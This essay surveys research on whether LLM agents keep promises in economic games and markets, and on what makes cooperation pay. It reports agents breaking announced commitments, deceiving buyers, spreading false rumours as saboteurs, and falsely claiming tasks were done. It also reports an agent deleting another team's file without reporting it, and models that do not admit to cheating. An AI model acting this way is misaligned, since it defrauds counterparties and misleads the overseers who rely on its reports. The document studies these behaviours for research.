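An agent that ignored its own announcements would also score high on this test, breaking half of them in the three games with two options and five-sixths in the three games with six. If each game counts equally, that averages 66.7%, the same as GPT-5-mini's rate. The announcements therefore influenced most of the models a little but didn't bind them.

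Many of the breaches hurt nobody. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, one can stay out and collect $1, and the other still gets $0. When a model could gain by breaking its promise without harming the group, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when the gain came at the group's expense. But a measure based on the group's total would miss the harm to A when B defaults, because a default only moves $100 from A to B.

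Shi and colleagues also had another model read the explanations that came with about 20,000 breaches. Most showed little or no sign that the model had recognised it was breaking a promise. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so this is weak evidence of what the models took into account.

### Promises that models chose to make

A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the agents write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose what to do.

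The breach rate depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in one game but did so 61.9% of the time in another. GPT-5.2's breach rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%. A model's honesty in one kind of deal is therefore a poor guide to its honesty in another. In the games with the most breaches, more than 90% of breaches were already in the agent's private plan. The plan is only text the model wrote, so it may not show how the model reached its decision.

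Breaking an announcement can even help the other players. In one game, five diners split a bill equally. If all of them order the cheap dish, each gains $3, and if all order the expensive one, each gains $2. If only one orders the expensive dish, that diner gains $6.80 and the others gain $1.80 each. GPT-5.2 agents usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so they gained $2 each. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they gained almost $3 each.

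Agents can also become more honest without cooperating. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played this game together, they began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, but they still earned only $2 each. Such honesty would help a supplier refuse a buyer that admitted it wouldn't pay, but the two still wouldn't trade.

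Agents that trusted announcements earned less than agents that broke their own. When one Llama agent joined four Claude agents, it gained an average of $0.02 a round, while each Claude agent gained $2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. This continued through all ten rounds, and Llama did slightly worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else's announcement. In the data-cleaning deal, A's choice of model could therefore matter as much as B's, because a model that believes announcements would give credit to buyers that a more sceptical model would refuse.

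### Promises an agent is unable to keep

B might also fail to pay because nothing makes it run on day 30. A language model acts only when a person or program calls it. If B answers "I'll pay you in 30 days" without scheduling the payment, it may never pay, even if its promise is otherwise sincere.

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how often models promise human users things they can't do. They sent five models 293 requests to do something later, such as remind the user the next morning to pay the rent. Without tools, four small open models gave a faulty reply 45.9% of the time. In 37.2% of replies they promised something they couldn't do, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done it already. The program that graded the replies tended to flag too many as faulty, but even a cautious correction leaves a failure rate of at least 31.5%.

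GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed only 4.4% of the time, mainly because it usually said it would be unable to help later. It also graded all the replies, including its own, which may have made its failure rate look lower than it was.

Even when the small models had a scheduler, they made 7.6% of their promises without using it. Telling the models that they couldn't act later reduced failures from 45.9% to 25% when they had no tools, but it made no difference when they had a scheduler. Checking each reply and making the model rewrite the faulty ones worked better.

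Nobody in this study gained by breaking a promise, so the results concern competence more than honesty. But before starting work, A can use the same remedy by asking B to schedule the payment with a program and show that it has done so. This protects A if B would otherwise lose track of the debt, though not if B cancels the payment or empties the account.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether models cooperate more when the rules give them a selfish reason to. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. They instructed each model to maximise its own points.

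One of the four games resembles the data-cleaning deal. The first player can invest or refuse, and the second can share the proceeds or keep them. If the first invests and the second shares, both get 10 points. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the first gets nothing. If the first refuses and the second would have kept everything, both get 4. The other games were a prisoner's dilemma, a contest in which players gain by undercutting each other's prices, and a shared fund that players can benefit from without contributing.

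The researchers compared the plain games with these additions:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see what each new partner did in its last three rounds. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediator.** The players propose and vote on rules for a program that can play on their behalf. A good rule for two players is to cooperate if both hand over their decision, and to defect if only one does.
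- **Contract.** The players propose and vote on payments between them that depend on what each one does. The payments apply only if everyone accepts.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if they did no better than if everyone had defected to 100% if they did as well as if everyone had cooperated. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others.

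| Rules | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Plain game | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts did best, but the software enforced them. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player gains 1 point by defecting against a partner that cooperates. If the contract makes the defector give that partner 2 points, it loses 1 point overall by defecting. The software moved those points automatically, so the defector couldn't withhold them. Without courts, A and B lack this kind of enforcement. The 80% shows that models can agree on good terms and respond to them when something else guarantees payment, as a bond or an escrow program might. It doesn't show that they would honour a contract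 without that guarantee.

Mediators relied on software too, which kept players from taking back a decision they had handed over. The mediator's rule is like the programs that cooperate only with their own copies, except that the players don't need to read each other's code.

Models were also worse at writing good terms in the game that most resembles a deal on credit. Most models' contracts would have made cooperation a stable outcome there only 50% to 67% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude's. But one good proposal can be enough for a group, since the players vote on which to adopt.

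Repetition needs no enforcer, but its result of 59% is lower than theory would suggest. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 point by defecting once and can then lose 1 point in every later round. With an 80% chance of another round each time, it can expect four more, so cooperation should be an easy choice. Weaker models explain part of the low result. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, often acted at random to stay unpredictable, even after it had worked out which action was best.

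The last column suggests that principals would see more cooperation if they kept replacing models that lost them money. But the simulation only changed how common the six models were. It didn't include any model that had learned a new way to cheat.

### Why a visible record did so little

A record of past behaviour encourages cooperation only if others reward a good record. In the reputation games, the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, so an agent had little reason to earn a good record.

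The models punished bad records, defecting at least 80% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But that partner might have been punishing another agent for cheating. If other agents treat punishment as cheating, they punish the punisher, and distrust can spread from one pair to the next, as it does in Kandori's model.

Cooperation fell from 32% to 23% with the fuller record, even though knowing whom a partner had defected against should have helped. The extra information may have confused the models. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in their reasoning for 58% of decisions in the reputation games. Defection also began early. In the price and shared-fund games, all the models except Gemini defected between 50% and 100% of the time in the first round, before anyone had a record.

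The models also cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though a good record is worth less in that case. They don't seem to have weighed the future value of their reputation, which the repayment condition assumes a borrower does.

### When victims can explain what happened

A study of gossip had much better results. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a game where one player can accept a loss to give another a larger gain. The same two players never meet twice, so the recipient can't return the favour. After each meeting, the recipient posts a public message about what the donor did, in a tone that ranges from praise to harsh criticism.

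Helping can then be in the donor's own interest. Suppose a gift costs the donor $1 and is worth $3 to the recipient. The players swap roles every round, so a donor that refuses saves $1 now but can lose a $3 gift in the next round if others hear about the refusal. Giving is better if the discount factor is above one-third, and the experiments mostly used 0.99.

The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models never gave anything without gossip, but gave between 69% and 100% of the time with it. These models mostly stopped giving when they knew which round would be the last, as theory predicts. Some chat models kept giving anyway and lost points as a result.

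To disrupt the system, the researchers also added an agent that never gave anything, and the others became less willing to help it as bad reports about it accumulated. They then added two agents that praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the pair's messages with their own experience.

The messages probably helped because they explained how to interpret an action. Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced the messages with an unexplained 1 or 0, and recovered only partly when they told the agents what the numbers meant. Unlike a list of actions, a victim's message can make clear that a donor refused out of greed and not to punish a cheat.

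The groups may also have agreed more easily because the agents in each main result all ran the same model, whereas Tewolde and colleagues mixed six models. Gossip also has to reach enough agents. Wu (2026) found in *Gossip Agents* that how far gossip spreads affects cooperation among simpler learning programs that aren't language models.

These results are encouraging for multilateral punishment, but the experiments were short. Each agent decided only four times whether to give, although its instructions described a game without a fixed end. In the main experiments, agents that cheated also couldn't escape their records by opening new accounts.

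### Ratings against a bond

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which GPT-4o runs both the buyers and the sellers. A seller earns $4 on a good product and $1 on a poor one that it describes honestly. If it sells a poor product as a good one, it earns $6 and the buyer loses $4. Buyers find out the true quality only after paying, and then leave a positive or negative rating.

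In a second version of the market, sellers could also pledge an $8 bond on a product they described as good. A buyer could challenge the description for $1, and the software gave the buyer the bond if the description was false. A seller who lies about a bonded product earns $6 if nobody challenges the lie and loses $2 if somebody does. Selling good products honestly is more profitable than lying if buyers challenge more than a quarter of the lies.

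| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Bonds reduced cheating and made buyers more willing to trade. As with the contracts in the previous experiment, the software judged every challenge correctly and collected every penalty. Real buyers would also need someone to decide whether a product was good.

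How much bonds help is uncertain. In the runs where sellers could exchange messages, the researchers also added financial pressures, such as higher platform fees or heavy debts. With ratings as the only safeguard, sellers then cheated on 7 to 10 sales per run, far below the original 45.8. Bonds nearly eliminated cheating when sellers faced higher fees or debts. But during a price war, bonds reduced it only from 9.8 sales to 8.0, a difference that could easily be chance in five runs.

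The researchers also asked the sellers about their plans before the sellers acted. In the market with only ratings, every seller planned to cheat near the end, and 63% planned to return under a new identity. The questions may have suggested some of these plans, but the plans match theory, which predicts that reputation works less well when sellers know which deal is their last and when they can easily take new names.

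### Eight rules in a barter market

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, ran a longer simulation with 18 traders powered by DeepSeek-V3. Each trader could make one of three goods but gained only by consuming the other two. In a trade, it could deliver its goods or take the other side's and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen told the traders that they had no obligation to cooperate, and during the 200 rounds they added 16 programs that always cheated.

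| Rule added to ordinary messages | Average total gain of an honest trader |
|---|---|
| Mediator that completes the trade if both sides use it | 1,556 |
| Public scores and freedom to change partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a fixed penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 852 |
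| Paying to punish other traders | 685 |

The mediator worked like a free escrow service. Traders used it for 58% of trades, and nobody cheated in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that being able to use it discouraged cheating even when traders dealt directly.

Contracts did worse than no added rule, although they succeeded in the simpler games. Traders broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due, though the programs that always cheated may have committed some of these breaches. Proposing, reviewing and signing contracts also slowed trade. Traders made 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only exchange messages.

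The judge resembled the law merchant. Victims gave up 1 point to file a complaint and received 3 if it succeeded, so they stood to gain by complaining about a clear case. The law merchant system depends on victims complaining whenever they stand to gain, but these traders rarely did, perhaps because they lost another 2 points if a complaint failed.

The traders with no added rule did fairly well because they kept dealing with the same seven to nine neighbours and could see how often each had cheated them. The prospect of future business with these neighbours already encouraged honest trade, so the other rules had less room to improve it.

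Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may be chance. In a later run, they replaced the simple cheats with language models told to sabotage the market, and honest traders' gains rose by 14%. The researchers think the saboteurs accidentally provided useful trade, but a lucky run could also explain it. The mediator's 29% advantage is larger than that 14% rise, but contracts and public scores were only 7% and 9% below the market with no added rule.

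The most damaging saboteurs spread rumours that were hard to disprove. They mentioned a real trade, then claimed that the partner was saving its best prices for someone else. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% over 50 rounds, although the mediator kept the market profitable. Gossip can help agents avoid cheats, but it can also damage their trust in honest partners.

### How much current models differ

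These experiments are better evidence about incentives than about how often deployed agents would default. Most of the agents played for points, under instructions to maximise their own payoff. A principal might instead tell its agent to honour every debt. No agent in these tests waited weeks for a large payment, as A does.

The evidence also comes from older models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even the newest models in the games and markets have successors. More recent evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was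 using and didn't report it.

The results below include figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the best and worst models is very large, and even two Google models are far apart. A supplier that knew only which company developed a model could therefore badly misjudge the risk.

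We can't read these percentages as default rates, because an agent that cheats on a task usually lets down its own user, while one that defaults on a debt saves its user money at a stranger's expense. A model could be honest with its user and still cheat a stranger when the user wants it to. But dishonesty may carry over from one setting to another. InternetUA describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways.

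### Can an honest model back a promise?

If developers trained a model so thoroughly that it paid its debts even when defaulting was safe and profitable, its promises would be credible without a bond, a court or the prospect of future business. If B were such a model and owed A $100 on the last day before B's operator shut it down, A would still expect to be paid.

But A has to know that B runs this model. Suppose honest models default on 1% of debts and dishonest ones on 60%. A can tolerate a default rate of at most 10% on the data-cleaning job, so it can lend to strangers only if no more than about 15% of them run dishonest models. Above that share, A has to refuse all strangers, including the honest ones.

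The share of dishonest models would probably rise if A lent to everyone. A principal that replaces an honest model with a dishonest one can keep $100 that it owes on its next debt, and A can't tell the two models apart. Honest models then cost their principals money without earning them any extra trust. Bad firms buy good names for a similar reason in Tadelis's model.

If A can identify the model, the incentive reverses, and B's principal profits from using a model that won't cheat on its behalf. At a discount factor of 0.8, a purely selfish B can credibly promise to repay only $40, so it can't get the $100 job on credit. An agent that A knows to be honest can get the job and earn its principal $10 a month.

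Asking B whether it is honest won't prove that it is, because a dishonest model can give the same answers. Models also don't reliably report their own conduct. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating when researchers asked. A long interview doesn't help much either, because B's principal can use an honest model to talk to A and a different program to decide whether to pay.

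Attestation could show which model decides whether to pay, as long as it also covers the model's instructions and the program controls the money. A company that hosts the model could instead sign a statement that the model made a particular decision. A would then be trusting a named company with a reputation to lose.

The model must also stay honest whatever its principal instructs. In the experiments with announcements, many models broke their word when simply told to maximise the payout. A useful test would be to tell a model to default on a real debt and measure how often it refuses. A principal can also retrain an open model it has downloaded, so a good test result applies only to the exact weights tested.

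Even an imperfect model could make other backing cheaper. In the earlier example, a guarantor expected 2% of its clients to default and charged $1.50 to cover a $100 debt. If the guarantor could verify that B ran a model with a default rate of 0.5%, its expected loss would fall from $1 to 25 cents, and it could charge 75 cents. To set that price, the guarantor would need records of how the same model had handled real debts under similar instructions.
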